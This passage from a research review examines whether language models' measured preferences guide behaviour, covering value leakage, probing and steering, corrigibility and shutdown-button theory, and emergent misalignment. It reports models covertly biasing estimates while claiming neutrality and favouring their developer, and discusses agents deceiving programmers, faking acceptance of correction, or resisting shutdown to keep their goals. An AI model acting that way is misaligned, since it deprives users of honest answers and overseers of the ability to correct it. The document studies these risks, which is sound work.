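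Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for the small effects on performance. Training may push models so strongly toward being helpful that their preferences barely show. If so, the preferences might appear in ambiguous situations or in models with weaker training. Alternatively, the rankings may be associations learned from text that have little influence on what the models try to do. They also kept reasoning to a minimum, so the results are weak evidence about models that have time to plan.

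### Do preferred outcomes motivate better work?

True-or-false questions leave little room for a model to try harder. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) instead had seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, do writing tasks: essays, grant proposal summaries, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese into English.

The researchers first used the method from *Utility Engineering* to fit utilities to each model's choices between outcomes. The outcomes were policies and numbers of lives saved, grouped by nationality, religion or animal species. The fits predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, so by the usual standard the models had coherent rankings. The researchers then told each model that its text was an entry in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. For each task, they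 compared a text written for an outcome in the top third of the model's ranking with one written for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other models judged which text was better without seeing the incentive.

| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked instead of low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Added plea for effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
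| Harmful outcome instead of no outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so a small benefit is possible, but it would be far smaller than the effect of asking for more effort. Because asking for more effort improved the writing, the lack of a difference can't be explained by the models already writing as well as they could.

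Models wrote no better essays when offered the incentive of saving 1,000 people than when no outcome was stated. This counts against the objection that a model had a reason to write well whether it ranked the lives at stake high or low, since saving lives is good either way. Wider gaps in utility made no difference either, nor did letting the models reason before they wrote. The models did write worse texts for harmful causes, which shows that information about consequences can affect their work. That effect may come from training to avoid helping with harmful requests, since the researchers picked causes that developers had probably trained the models against.

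Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these rankings don't work as incentives, and that a disturbing preference is therefore not necessarily a safety concern. The first conclusion is fairly well supported for writing quality in the models they tested, which didn't include the most advanced ones. The second is less certain, because a biased adviser can do harm by recommending the wrong option, which takes no more effort than recommending the right one.

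### Preferences that leak into answers

Models' preferences sometimes affect answers that should be neutral. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates that are hard to check, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend. In one version, money would go to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a threshold and to a bad cause if it didn't. The other version swapped the causes. An honest estimate should be the same in both, but most models' estimates leaned toward the side of the threshold that would help the good cause.

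In one run, the good cause would benefit only if Claude Opus 4.6's estimate was 40 million or lower. The summary of its reasoning starts with an estimate of 54 million. The model then revised its assumptions several times, reaching 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly stating that it was ignoring the bet. Qwen models had a similar bias, but their reasoning often acknowledged it. Betley and colleagues call the leakage covert when a user who believed the model's statements would think the answer was unbiased.

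In most of their tests, the researchers inferred the model's values from the biased behavior itself. The giraffe experiment therefore shows that a preference can affect an answer, but not that a ranking measured elsewhere would have predicted it. Their test with leisure activities addresses this question more directly. Models first said which activities they preferred. In a separate conversation, a user who couldn't decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. GPT and Gemini models and some Claude models more often picked activities for which they had stated a stronger preference. The bias remained when the models had access to a clock they could have used to choose randomly.

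These results may be compatible with the null results on writing. When a model recommends a charity, estimates a number or breaks a tie, it chooses among several acceptable answers, and a slight preference can decide the choice. Writing a better essay requires the model to perform better, and a slight preference may not be enough to cause that. An exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues complicates this explanation, because models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favored the recipient. It isn't obvious why a preferred recipient should motivate a model more than a preferred outcome in a writing competition, unless models treat a transfer they make themselves differently from a prize that a sponsor might fund later.

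The biases in these experiments were often small, and some of the tasks were artificial. The biases also varied a lot between models. For example, Claude models gave a lower probability that the "AI bubble" would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, their developer, than when the user was thinking of investing in OpenAI. GPT models did not favor OpenAI in this way.

### Choosing in free text

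Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models' utilities predict their decisions by asking open questions instead of forced-choice ones, such as which single painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. They then checked whether the model's answer had the highest utility of all the possible answers. The share of answers that did rose with capability and exceeded 60% in the largest models.

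If each question had 20 possible answers, a model that chose at random would match only 5% of the time, so 60% would be a strong result. The score also counts all mismatches equally, whether the model picked its second favorite or its least favorite, so some of the remaining 40% could be near-ties.

Mazeika and colleagues take the rise as a sign that larger models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions. A simpler explanation is that the two formats are versions of the same question. A model that names the museum's most famous painting in free text will probably also pick it in pairwise comparisons. The result shows that the ranking isn't an artifact of answering with a single letter. But saying which painting it would save is still stating a preference, so the result isn't yet evidence about what the model does.

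*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) compared statements with behavior more directly. The researchers observed which source a model sided with when two contradicted each other. They also asked the model which was more credible, for example a newspaper or a named individual. In 139 of 195 combinations of model and source types, the model's stated preference was in the same direction as its behavior and significantly stronger. In 38, its stated preference and its behavior were both significant but in opposite directions.

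Stated preferences usually matched the direction of the models' behavior, but they tended to exaggerate its strength, and in about a fifth of cases the behavior went the other way. The models also agreed with one another more in their stated preferences (coefficient of agreement 0.77) than in their behavior (0.59). Mazeika and colleagues based their finding of utility convergence on stated preferences, so it may overstate how alike the models would be in practice.

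*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* found that models playing strategic games consistently favored their own payoff more than their separately measured preferences predicted. In the separate measurements, the models expressed more concern for other players and the environment. Part of the gap may come from mistakes in play, so the researchers estimated preferences and decision errors together.

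### Reading a utility and changing it

If utilities guide a model's behavior, there should be something inside the model that does the guiding. Mazeika and colleagues' evidence for this is their linear probes, which estimate an outcome's utility from h, the list of numbers that makes up a model's internal activity at a given layer, or stage of processing:

û = w · h + b.

Training selects the weights w and the constant b that best predict the model's choices. For each model, Mazeika and colleagues report the highest accuracy across its layers.

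Reading a utility this way doesn't show that the model uses it. A speedometer accurately shows a car's speed, but moving the needle by hand doesn't make the car go faster. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about probes that detect emotions.

Even when a model does use the information, the best direction for reading it from the model's activity can differ from the direction in which the activity moves when the information changes. Suppose the activity consists of two numbers, h₁ = u + n and h₂ = n, where u is the utility and n is noise. A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers the utility perfectly, because subtracting h₂ cancels the noise. But when the utility rises and the noise stays the same, only h₁ changes, so the activity moves in the direction (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) to the activity to raise the utility would therefore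 also change h₂, which doesn't depend on the utility.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives the general rule that the direction in which the activity varies is proportional to Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of h. In the example, if u and n are independent and each has a variance of 1, Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and multiplying it by w = (1, −1) gives (1, 0).

This difference matters in real models, although it is hard to predict which direction will work. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied how a small Llama model handles conflicting instructions. It tested several directions for steering the model, which means adding a direction to the model's activity while it runs. The compliance score was 0.132 without steering. The direction that best separated the two cases in the model's activity raised the score to only 0.156 and caused refusals and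 repetitive text. The average of four separate probes separated the cases less well but raised the score to 0.530.

Gilg and colleagues did this kind of experiment for preferences when they changed Gemma's choices between tasks by steering along a probe's direction. In their additional results, steering worked best at layer 23, while the probe carried over best to new cases at layer 32, so the best layer for reading a preference can differ from the best layer for changing it. Steering worked about equally well when one of the two tasks was harmful.

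When the researchers steered on only one of two harmless tasks, lowering the signal enough always made Gemma choose the other task, but raising it made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose the steered one. In a Thurstonian model, only the difference between two utilities matters, so raising one task's utility should have the same effect as lowering the other's by the same amount. The signal may therefore act as a warning that can rule a task out, rather than as a score.

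All of these results concern a choice between two options, the format the researchers used to train the probe. A fairly simple experiment would connect them with the work on behavior by steering the signal for a charity or a nationality and checking whether the model's donation advice, refusals or writing change with it.

### Different values for different tasks

A ranking might influence behavior and still look inconsistent because different tasks bring out different values. *Alignment Revisited* measures how far a model's decisions in specific cases depart from the principles it endorses in general. The researchers wrote 23 general questions, rephrased each in ten ways and paired it with several concrete scenarios. If P(A) is the probability that a model favors principle A in general, the deviation is

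D = |P(A | context) − P(A)|.

The deviation averaged 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Individual questions ranged from no deviation to a complete reversal. Some of the deviation is sampling noise. If a model favored each principle half the time in both settings, and the researchers estimated each probability from ten answers, the deviation would average about 0.18 by chance.

The larger problem is that some of the paired questions are about different things. One general question is whether people prioritize physical attractiveness over financial success when choosing a partner. In the matching scenario, the model plays Peter and chooses between two women who differ in looks and income. The general question is about how people behave, so a model could answer yes and still have Peter choose the richer woman without contradicting itself. Another general question is whether it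 is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. Its scenarios vary whether a self-driving car would hit one bystander or two, which is a relevant difference.

A third pair is a better test. The model first says whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, then chooses "she" or "he" for a nurse and for an engineer. A model that endorses the principle and then picks "she" for the nurse and "he" for the engineer has violated it, because the change of job doesn't justify the change of pronoun.

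Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, started from real conversations instead of invented dilemmas and organized the values that appeared in them into a hierarchy. Such conversations show which values come up in use, but they are weak evidence of how a model ranks them, because users decide what to talk about. A model might express patience when it tutors a child and thoroughness when it checks a contract, but this does not show which it would choose if the two conflicted. To learn that, researchers need cases where serving one value means giving up some of another.

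*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 generated scenarios that force a choice between values. Model families differed systematically in their priorities, even though their developers train them for similar purposes. The models violated their developers' specifications (the documents that describe how a model should behave) 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios where they disagreed strongly as in other scenarios.

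Twelve models with different but perfectly stable rankings would still disagree, so disagreement between models doesn't show that any one of them is inconsistent. The researchers also found that some principles in the specifications contradict each other and that others are too vague to settle a case. If a specification requires a model both to respect a user's choices and to protect the user from harm, a model that favors respect in one case and protection in another may be responding to the severity of the harm or to the wording. A researcher could tell which by changing only the wording.

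Betley and colleagues' experiments show a clear failure under that kind of control. The name of the company a user wants to invest in is almost irrelevant to a forecast for the whole industry, so when Claude's forecast changes with the name, sensitivity to context doesn't justify the change. But the change might come from a stable preference for Anthropic, so an answer that varies with an irrelevant detail can be evidence for or against a stable ranking.

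## The argument that a stable ranking is harder to correct

If a model gives biased advice or values some lives above others, its developers will want to change that. The work may be harder if the cause is a stable ranking rather than a context-dependent bias. The argument for this has four premises:

1. A context-dependent bias has a trigger, which developers can find and then remove or average out. A stable ranking has none.
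2. A ranking determines choices that nobody has tested, so developers who correct answers one by one leave the rest as they were.
3. A model can deny a preference that its choices imply, so asking it outright may not reveal the ranking.
4. An agent guided by a ranking has a reason, judged by that ranking, to keep it.

Correction would be slow if triggers were missing, choices went untested, or the model denied having the ranking. It would be more worrying if an agent had a reason to keep its ranking, because it could act on that reason and work against the people trying to correct it.

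### Triggers and untested choices

Developers can correct a bias more easily when something specific triggers it. The imaginary Model B tends to pick whichever option comes first, so averaging its answers over both orders cancels out the bias. Averaging doesn't remove Model D's preference for x, which appears in both English and French. Because no particular language or phrase causes that preference, developers can't fix it by avoiding one.

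But a bias can be hard to correct even without a stable ranking behind it, because knowing the trigger doesn't remove the bias from the model. Order effects are among the best-known biases in language models, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 still has a strong one, and users don't average its answers over both orders. Other triggers are hard to identify, such as whatever in the rewritten Reddit posts changed models' verdicts.

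A stable ranking is also easier for developers to find, because it appears in whatever context they test. A bias that appears only in Arabic will go unnoticed until somebody tests the model in Arabic. And some rankings do have a trigger of sorts, since one sentence naming a politician was enough to give Llama 3.3 70B a different ranking. The premise about triggers therefore seems fairly weak.

The premise about untested choices is better supported, because GPT-4o's utilities in *Utility Engineering* predicted held-out choices well. If developers corrected the model's answers on the 8,965 pairs used to fit those utilities and changed nothing else, most of its answers on the other 115,785 pairs would still follow the old ranking.

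This argument assumes that each correction changes only one answer. If a model chooses by comparing something like scores, training might change a score instead. Moving one outcome from 100th place to 400th reverses its comparison with each of the 300 outcomes it passes, so one successful correction would change 300 answers, while 300 unrelated habits might need 300 corrections. Mazeika and colleagues are hopeful for this reason, arguing that if models have internal values, intervening on them could be more direct and effective than shaping outputs. Their probes suggest where in a model to look for those values.

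The effect of a correction depends on what the model learns from it. Suppose developers train a model to treat American and Japanese lives equally. It might learn that all lives count equally, or it might learn an exception for questions that mention those two countries. If it learned the exception, the other 54 pairs among the eleven countries in the exchange-rate chart would stay as they were. Mazeika and colleagues report that the effects of retraining a small Llama model carried over to choices outside the training set, which is some evidence that a model can learn the general rule. There also may not always be one place to intervene, since the steering that controlled Gemma's choices between tasks had no comparable effect on a larger Qwen model.

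### Preferences that a model denies

GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people to another's, even though its choices imply that it does. The denial needn't be a lie, because a model that answers one question at a time has no record of its answers to thousands of others, and developers train assistants not to rank groups of people. Further training against biased statements might only reinforce a denial that already sounds right, without changing the choices.

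This difficulty isn't specific to rankings, because models can also be wrong about their context-dependent biases. A model with Model B's habit could sincerely deny favoring the first option, because it has no access to the answer it would have given with the options reversed.

Models can also report some rankings quite accurately. In the donation study by Slama and colleagues, for example, the models' direct rankings closely matched their pairwise choices. Asking outright probably fails mostly on topics where training has taught the model which answer is acceptable, such as the relative value of human lives.

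Even then, a developer can infer the preference from many forced choices, as Mazeika and colleagues did. This would be much less reliable if the model also changed its choices to conceal its preferences. If the premise about keeping a ranking is true, the model would have a reason to do so.

### Why an agent might keep its goals

The idea that an AI system would protect its goals predates today's language models. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", or tendencies that are present unless explicitly counteracted. One of these drives leads almost all systems to protect their utility functions from modification.

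*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) illustrates this with a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. If someone tried to make it value checkers as well, it would resist, because the change would lead it to play less chess. Suppose it now wins ten games of chess a day, and after the change would win five games of chess and five of checkers. The robot has to decide whether to allow the change while it still cares only about chess, so it would count this as a loss of five wins, even if the new utility function would rate both outcomes equally.

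The same reasoning applies to an agent that values one Japanese life as much as ten American lives. If its developers made it value all lives equally, it would start saving two Americans over one Japanese person. By its present ranking, two American lives are worth a fifth of a Japanese life, so each such decision would lose four fifths of a Japanese life. The agent would therefore have a reason to prevent the correction.

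An agent may resist correction even if it understands the mistake. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) consider an agent that maximizes a utility function U and learns that its programmers meant to give it a different one, U*. Switching to U* would usually lead to worse results as measured by U, so by default the agent has an incentive to prevent the switch, and possibly to deceive the programmers into thinking that it already has the goals they intended.

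In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls the preservation of one's goals "goal-content integrity" and restricts the argument to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. An agent should be willing to revise its other goals when it learns something new. This restriction matters for language models because a fitted utility function doesn't separate final goals from beliefs about how to achieve them. A model might rank a charity low because it wrongly believes that the charity wastes money. The model would have no reason to protect that part of its ranking, and evidence about the charity's accounts could correct the error.

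Bostrom also describes situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals. It might do so to become a more trustworthy partner, to satisfy other people's preferences about its goals, or to save the resources needed to store a part of its utility function that it will hardly ever use. It might also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Omohundro adds that a system may accept new goals when the alternative is worse, much as a criminal might agree to rehabilitation to avoid prison.

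Developers can make such a threat, since they can delete a model that refuses to change. But an agent that accepts correction only to avoid deletion has just as much reason to pretend to accept it. Soares and colleagues mention that an agent might pursue U* only until it is powerful enough to escape correction, and then return to U.

### Making correction part of the ranking

Developers might avoid the conflict by giving the agent a ranking that favors correction. Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it at least tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must also not manipulate or deceive them, and it should repair broken safety measures or at least report them. Finally, it must preserve their ability to correct it and any new agents it builds.

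They study the problem in a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets utility from its normal work. If somebody does, it gets a utility of c for shutting down, and the difficulty is choosing c.

For example, suppose the agent's work is worth 100 and there is an even chance that the programmers will press the button. The agent can behave normally, deceive the programmers so that the chance of a press falls to 10%, or behave alarmingly so that it rises to 90%. Deceiving or alarming them takes effort and reduces the value of its work to 90. The expected utilities are:

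- normal behavior: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5c
- deception: 0.9 × 90 + 0.1c
- alarming behavior: 0.1 × 90 + 0.9c

The agent behaves normally only if c is between 77.5 and 102.5. Deception is better for the agent below this range, and alarming behavior is better above it. If manipulation reduces the agent's utility by 1 instead of 10, the safe range shrinks to between 97.75 and 100.25.

Soares and colleagues prove the general result that the agent will accept a loss to prevent a press if c is too low and to cause one if c is too high. In their simple model, setting c equal to the most the agent could get from its normal work removes both incentives. But they could not find a utility function that met all their requirements, one of which is that any new agents the agent builds must also obey shutdown commands.

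They also doubt that a penalty for deception would solve the problem. The agent would still benefit from misleading its programmers, so it would have a reason to look for methods that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. Making the agent uncertain about its utility function isn't enough either. An agent told to learn what maximizes people's inner satisfaction might investigate which drugs work best, and then resist being turned off because it could no longer drug people. It would still reject the objection that satisfaction was the wrong goal, even if it were open to evidence about what satisfies people.

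### What goal preservation requires

Coherent preferences alone don't give a system a reason to protect them. A program that always picks the longer of two sentences has a coherent ranking, but it doesn't rank changes to itself and can't predict their effects. An agent has a reason to keep its ranking only if it ranks changes to itself directly or cares about later outcomes that those changes would affect. A model that cared only about its answer to the current question would have no reason to protect the preferences it would use on the next one.

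The agent must also be able to plan. Soares and colleagues say that corrigibility problems arise only when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider options such as disabling its shutdown code or manipulating its programmers. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, adds that the problem is worse for an agent that updates its values while performing tasks, because its current values can repeatedly influence what it learns.

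Finally, the ranking has to guide what the agent does. The evidence is mixed. Models' rankings predicted their donation advice well, but the prospect of a preferred outcome did not make them write better essays. A preference too weak to improve an essay may also be too weak to motivate a plan to deceive developers.

Probably the best argument that a stable ranking would be harder to correct than a context-dependent bias is that an agent with a stable ranking would have the same reason to protect it in every context, so its efforts could add up. Suppose, by contrast, that Model C, which prefers x in English and y in French, were an agent that could plan. When it planned in English, it would have a reason to protect its preference for x and even to get rid of its French preference for y. When it planned in French, it would have the opposite reason, and might undo what it had done in English.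 The argument applies only to agents that meet the other conditions.

Some philosophers reject the idea that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that abandoning a goal does not make an agent fail to take the means to a goal it has, because the agent has not yet failed to pursue the goal before the change and no longer has it afterward.

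This may well show that giving up a goal is not irrational, but it gives less reason to expect that an agent will accept correction by other people. An agent deciding whether to hide its values from its developers still has its old goal, and hiding them may be an effective way to achieve it. Predicting that the agent will resist requires assuming only that it tends to do what serves its current goals, whether or not rationality demands this.

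Sharadin (2024) criticizes a different part of the reasoning, the idea of an action "promoting" a goal. He considers two accounts of promotion and argues that both undermine the worrying conclusions about existential risk that people have drawn from such arguments. Those conclusions are much stronger than the claim that an agent would have some reason to keep its goals, so his objection could succeed without refuting that claim.

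### Does a capable agent need a complete ranking?

A model with scattered biases might still develop a ranking as it becomes more capable. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive in circles forever, wasting time and fuel. Competitors can exploit such cycles for profit, which puts pressure on agents to remove them. Omohundro expects self-improving AI systems to remove even weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, until they behave as if they were maximizing expected utility.

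The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes this. Agents with cyclic preferences are easy to exploit, but an agent can have incomplete preferences without being exploitable. Suppose an agent prefers $3,100 to $3,000 but has no preference between either sum and a car. It might swap $3,100 for the car, then swap the car for $3,000, and end up $100 worse off. It can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already given up. Under that rule, once it has swapped the $3,100 for the car, it refuses the $3,000 and keeps the car. It has lost nothing by its own standards, and it still has no preference between the car and either sum.

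This shows that a capable agent could have incomplete preferences, but not that training will produce one. Larger models are more decisive, which might suggest that they have fewer gaps in their preferences, but forced choices are poorly suited to finding such gaps.

Thornley proposes using such gaps to make agents willing to be shut down. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), he proves that agents whose preferences satisfy some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. Completeness is one of the conditions he suggests giving up. An agent could then prefer one future to another if it shuts down at the same time in both, but have no preference between them if the shutdown times differ.

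Suppose the chess robot will win ten games if it shuts down at noon and 3,000 if it shuts down next year. Under Thornley's proposal, it has no preference between these futures, and it would still have none if the 3,000 became 4,000. Now suppose that hiding its off switch would make an early shutdown less likely, but the robot would win one game fewer in either case, nine if it shut down at noon or 2,999 if it shut down next year. Hiding the switch is worse for each shutdown time, and the robot doesn't prefer the later one. If it also follows a rule against choosing options that are worse in this way, it will leave the switch alone, and its developers can turn the robot off and retrain it.

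Indifference would be much more fragile. In the shutdown-button example, the agent was indifferent to a press only when c was exactly 100, and a large enough error in either direction gave it a reason to interfere. A gap in its preferences doesn't depend on such a precise balance. Developers would still need to ensure that the gap held in every context, including unusual ones, so the proposal itself relies on a stable pattern of preferences. If it works, an agent could have stable preferences about chess, charities and human lives and still not resist correction.

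### The corrigibility score

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models dislike the idea of having their preferences changed. They took pairs of outcomes from their list and, for each pair, described a future in which the model's preference had reversed. For example, if a model prefers a 10% fall in global poverty to a kayak, the new outcome is a future in which it prefers the kayak. They defined the severity of a reversal as the gap between the two original utilities,

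Δ(o₁, o₂) = |U(o₁) − U(o₂)|.

They then added these reversals to the list of outcomes, fitted the utilities again, and calculated the correlation between the reversals' severity and their utility. This correlation is the *corrigibility score*. A negative score means the model tends to give lower utility to more severe reversals.

The score fell as models became more capable, and its correlation with MMLU accuracy was −0.64. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models are less inclined to accept substantial changes to their values, but add that the results "do not indicate that present-day models actively resist interventions on their values". The score comes from answers to forced-choice questions about hypothetical futures. The models had no opportunity to deceive anyone, disable a button or interfere with their training, so the score measures very little of what Soares and colleagues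 mean by corrigibility.

Even as a measure of stated dislike, the score is flawed, because it reflects how a model ranks reversals relative to one another, not how much it likes or dislikes them overall. Suppose one model assigns utilities of 2.9, 2.8 and 2.7 to reversals of severity 1, 2 and 3, which would put them among its favorite outcomes. It would score −1, the lowest possible. Another model that assigns them utilities of −3, −3.1 and −3, among its least favorite outcomes, would score 0 and so appear more willing to change.

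Part of the trend could also come from measurement noise, as with utility convergence. Smaller models' utilities are probably noisier, so their scores would be closer to 0 even if their preference against reversals were just as strong.

Models may dislike the reversals because of the new preferences they describe. Most people would be sorry to hear that an AI system had come to prefer a kayak to a fall in global poverty, even if they fully supported developers being able to retrain it. The reversal described also need not be a correction, since an accident or an attack could cause it. Researchers could vary who makes the change and why, for example by saying that the developers found and fixed a mistake in the model's values. They could also describe the same reversal in a different AI system. If a model disliked the reversal equally in itself and in the other system, it would probably be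 objecting to the new preference rather than to being changed.

A model could dislike a change and still cooperate with it, as an employee might carry out a policy they voted against. It could also say it welcomes correction and then resist it. Soares and colleagues' reasoning implies that an agent that wanted to protect its goals would have a motive to say this.

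## What happens when a model's preferences are retrained

To test whether a ranking is hard to correct, developers can retrain the model and measure what changes. If the model then gives the desired answers, it may have a new ranking, or it may only have learned how to answer one type of question.

### What would count as a changed ranking

Suppose a model values one Japanese life as much as ten American lives, and its developers retrain it on thousands of forced-choice questions in which all lives count equally. If they have changed its ranking and not just its answers, the change should pass five tests:

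- It carries over to outcomes that the training questions left out, such as lives in other countries.
- It carries over to other question formats, such as ratings and written advice.
- It carries over to other languages.
- It affects the model's conduct, such as which charities it recommends.
- It survives further training on unrelated tasks.

Testing whether retraining changed a model's conduct requires measuring that conduct beforehand. Zhou and Ackerman found that models wrote no better essays for outcomes they ranked highly, so a new ranking probably wouldn't affect their essays either. Training the model further tests whether the change lasts, since the old ranking could return even after the new one had appeared in every context.

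### Retraining on a simulated citizen assembly

Mazeika and colleagues tried to replace a model's preferences with those of a citizen assembly, a group of people chosen by lot to settle a contested issue. They simulated the assembly with a language model:

1. They wrote 12,746 forced-choice questions about 373 outcomes.
2. For each question, they had Llama 3.3 70B play six US citizens. Each citizen had an age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, income, marital status and state from US census data, and a randomly assigned party.
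3. Each citizen voted for one of the two outcomes. The share of votes for option A became the target p.
4. They fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 10,196 of the questions. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller dataset.)
5. They tested it on the other 2,550 questions.

The training minimized

−p ln P(A) − (1 − p) ln P(B),

where P(A) and P(B) are the model's probabilities of answering "A" and "B". This is lowest when P(A) equals p, so if four of the six citizens chose option A, the model should learn to answer "A" two thirds of the time. To preserve the model's general abilities, a second term penalized changes in its internal activity on a collection of ordinary instructions.

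The model agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2% of the test questions before the training and 90.6% afterwards. The second score may be close to the best possible, because six votes are a noisy sample. If 70% of all simulated citizens would choose option A, a sample of six would favor A only about 74% of the time, split evenly 19% of the time, and favor option B 7% of the time.

The experiment shows that simple fine-tuning on a fairly small dataset can greatly change a small model's stated preferences. It is weaker evidence that the model's ranking changed, because each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so the test questions mostly recombined outcomes from training.

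Some test questions may have repeated pairs of outcomes from the training set. The formula that Mazeika and colleagues normally use to set the number of pairs gives 6,373 for 373 outcomes. That is exactly half the number of questions, so each pair probably appeared in both orders. If the researchers split the questions at random, about four fifths of the test questions were training questions with the options swapped, but none were if they kept both orders of each pair in the same set. The sizes of the training and test sets fit either method.

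Part of the improvement could also come from removing an order effect. Suppose a model had the same ranking as the assembly but answered "A" on 54% of questions regardless of the options. It would agree with the assembly about 73% of the time. Training on both orders would penalize this bias, and agreement would rise without any change in the ranking. Researchers could check this by comparing how often the model gave the same letter in both orders before and after training.

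The test that came closest to measuring behavior asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. After retraining, the share of answers that matched the model's highest-utility option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model mostly kept using its utilities. But the score could have stayed near 30% even if training had changed none of the open answers, as long as most of the top-ranked options stayed the same. A better test would use only questions where training changed the top-ranked option, and check whether the open answer changed too. The penalty on changes in internal activity may have made a change in the open answers less likely, since it was meant to keep the model the same on ordinary requests.

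The researchers also report less political bias. On a chart based on utilities for US policy proposals, the retrained model moved away from the cluster of other language models. However, Llama 3.3 70B simulated both the citizens whose votes set the retraining target and the politicians on the chart used to measure the result. The prompt also told the simulated citizens not to assume far-left views if they were Democrats and not to assume moderate views if they were Republicans, which probably moved the average vote to the right. A real assembly would also have discussed the questions before voting.

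The experiment didn't test other languages or further training. Mazeika and colleagues call it a proof of concept, a modest claim that the experiment supports well.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments that made models behave worse provide better evidence that the effects of retraining can spread. Betley and other researchers (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) builds on this discovery.

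Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect after training GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct answers in the same areas didn't become misaligned. The effect also appeared when the researchers rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers through reinforcement learning, even though a reward contains far less information than a written answer.

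This is evidence that training a model on some answers also changes its other answers. A model trained on insecure code, for example, does not otherwise stay normal. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect varies between test questions. They could partly predict which answers would become misaligned by looking at the model's internal activity on those questions before the training.

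Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature was especially active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters in pre-training, including malicious ones. On this account, training on bad answers strengthens a character who would give such answers, so the model also takes on that character's other behavior.

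In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in normal models and returned misaligned models to nearly normal rates. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

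If this explanation is right, the training changes which role a model plays by default instead of building a new ranking outcome by outcome. A correction might spread just as widely if it strengthened a role with better preferences. But these experiments measured answers to open questions without fitting utilities, so they don't show what happened to any ranking. They also made an assistant malicious, and making an existing ranking fairer might be harder.

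### How easily the shift reverses

Wang and colleagues then tried to reverse the misalignment in the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code. Fine-tuning it on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step, reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice, which was unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5%.

Recovery was less complete on a wider set of bad behaviors, some of which did not fully return to their original levels within 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice apparently suppressed the broad misalignment without fully removing the narrow habit that had caused it. Wang and colleagues caution that light fine-tuning won't necessarily fix other kinds of misalignment.

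Quick reversals can also be an artifact of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in response length. After the researchers equalized the lengths, they could move models through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The disposition's apparent permanence had depended on response length, a superficial feature of the data. Researchers who retrain a ranking should therefore match the new examples to the old ones in length and style.

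*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) discusses evidence that measured rates of misalignment shift substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. The usual score also doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The paper proposes a benchmark that addresses this by comparing each harmful dataset with a similar harmless one and measuring eight kinds of misbehavior alongside capability and refusals.

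*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that earlier researchers tried to prevent the shift by adding a training penalty for using the internal features linked to misalignment. The penalty stopped working by the second pass through the data because the model had learned another way to produce the behavior. The paper's own method instead blocks the relevant directions completely, and the misalignment did not return on a second pass. If a developer corrects a ranking by changing one internal signal, the model could similarly learn another way to produce the old ranking, so testing the signal alone would not be enough.

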